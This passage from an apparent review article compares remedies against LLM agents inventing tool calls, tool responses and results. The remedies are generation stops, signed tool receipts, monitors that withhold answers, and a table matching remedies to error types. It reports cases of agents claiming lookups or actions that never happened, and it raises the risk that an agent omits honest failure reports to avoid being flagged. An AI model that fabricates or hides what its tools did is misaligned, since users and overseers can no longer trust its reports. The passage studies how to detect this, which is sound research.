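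A stop on the word "Observation" doesn't work if the model goes straight from "Action" to "Final Answer", because it never writes that word. Gurram therefore proposes stopping generation directly after the action, or rejecting any final answer that follows a call the harness hasn't run, but did not test either. The closest evidence is that Qwen2.5-14B called tools far more often with native function calling, but that interface may differ in other ways, so the increase can't be attributed to the stop alone.

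Stops can also fail for technical reasons. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models did not stop at "Observation", probably because they split the text into tokens differently. The developers changed the word to "Response" for those models. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report in which a model ran past the stop and made up the tool's response.

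A working stop prevents the model from writing the tool's reply itself after making a call, but it doesn't ensure that the model makes a call or reports the reply correctly. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the model always made a real call and received a real response, but still invented some of the missing values. Naming a failure state in the instructions nearly eliminated this, so it could help to use both remedies together.

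### Comparing reports with signed receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the harness runs each tool and keeps a receipt where the model can't change it. The receipt records the tool's name, the number of results, key facts from the output and the time. The harness signs each receipt with a code, which it calculates from the record using a secret key that the model never sees. Other software then compares the model's claims with the receipts. The doctor's assistant couldn't produce a valid receipt for a lookup that never ran. If the lookup did run and found nothing, the software would compare the claim of 312 participants with a receipt showing zero results.

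Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with planted falsehoods, 200 of each type, and on 600 correct responses.

| Planted falsehood | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a real result | 89.1% |
| A wrong count from a real result | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
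| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the average would be 87% if the six groups were equal in size. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. For example, Basu planted an invented call by inserting an identifier that matched no receipt, whereas a real agent might just write that it had checked the registry.

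*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) used errors that models made themselves. Two models completed 60 runs with real tool servers, some of which were made to fail. The system checked each claim of a completed action, such as saving a file, against signed receipts. It caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 honest responses (38%).

Seven of those false alarms were statements of the form "attempted X, but failed", which users need when a tool breaks. Maxwell accepts false alarms because each causes only one retry, whereas a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. But an agent that has to rewrite its honest reports of failure might learn or be prompted to leave them out, and users would then not find out about the failures. Maxwell's system would also probably let the participant count of 312 through, because it examines claims that the agent changed something, and a participant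 count is a claim about what the registry contains.

Cruder comparisons can do worse than withholding answers at random. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer if the agent's tool calls had repeatedly failed or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of all answers and appeared to cut wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. Withholding the same number at random would have cut them to 37.1%. When Gurram rescored the runs against the correct tool data, the monitor had withheld 100 wrong answers, fewer than the 130 expected by chance. The number rule did particularly badly, partly because list numbering and parts of dates triggered it.

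Receipts verify only what the tool returned. If the agent looks up the wrong trial, the receipt will correctly confirm the participant count for that wrong trial. If the database is wrong, the receipt will have a valid signature for a false number. A model can also draw a bad conclusion from an accurate record, or paraphrase it misleadingly without changing any of the facts in the receipt.

### Which remedies address which errors

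Basu's trial comes closest to testing one remedy on all three kinds of error. It covered near-misses in reported results, tool calls that never happened, and sources that the agent never fetched, although an unfetched source may still be real. Tay's test covered both invented references and real ones with wrong details. The other trials counted only one kind of error or grouped all wrong answers together.

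In the table, "measured" means a trial counted the error or something close to it. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the remedy works or from indirect evidence.

| Remedy | Near-misses | Invented references | Invented tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval or search | Measured for all wrong short answers: down 15 points in one model, up 1 in another | Measured: none in 100 references from two academic search tools | Untested |
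| Abstention training | Measured for all wrong short answers: down 33 points in Llama and 48 in Qwen | Untested | Untested |
| Database checks | Measured for details of references: wrong details in 14 of 93 matches; misses unknown | Measured: 91% of flags correct in the largest audit; misses unknown | Inferred: no effect |
| Call validation | Measured for false calls of all kinds: agents repaired 95 of 100 after a warning | Inferred: no effect | Untested: trials counted faulty calls, not false reports |
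| Generation stops | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: fewer, because the tool runs before the model answers |
| Signed receipts | Measured on planted errors: detected 88% of wrong counts and 89% of wrong facts | Measured on a related planted error: detected 78% of unfetched sources | Measured: detected 94% of planted calls and 25 of 26 unsupported claims of action |
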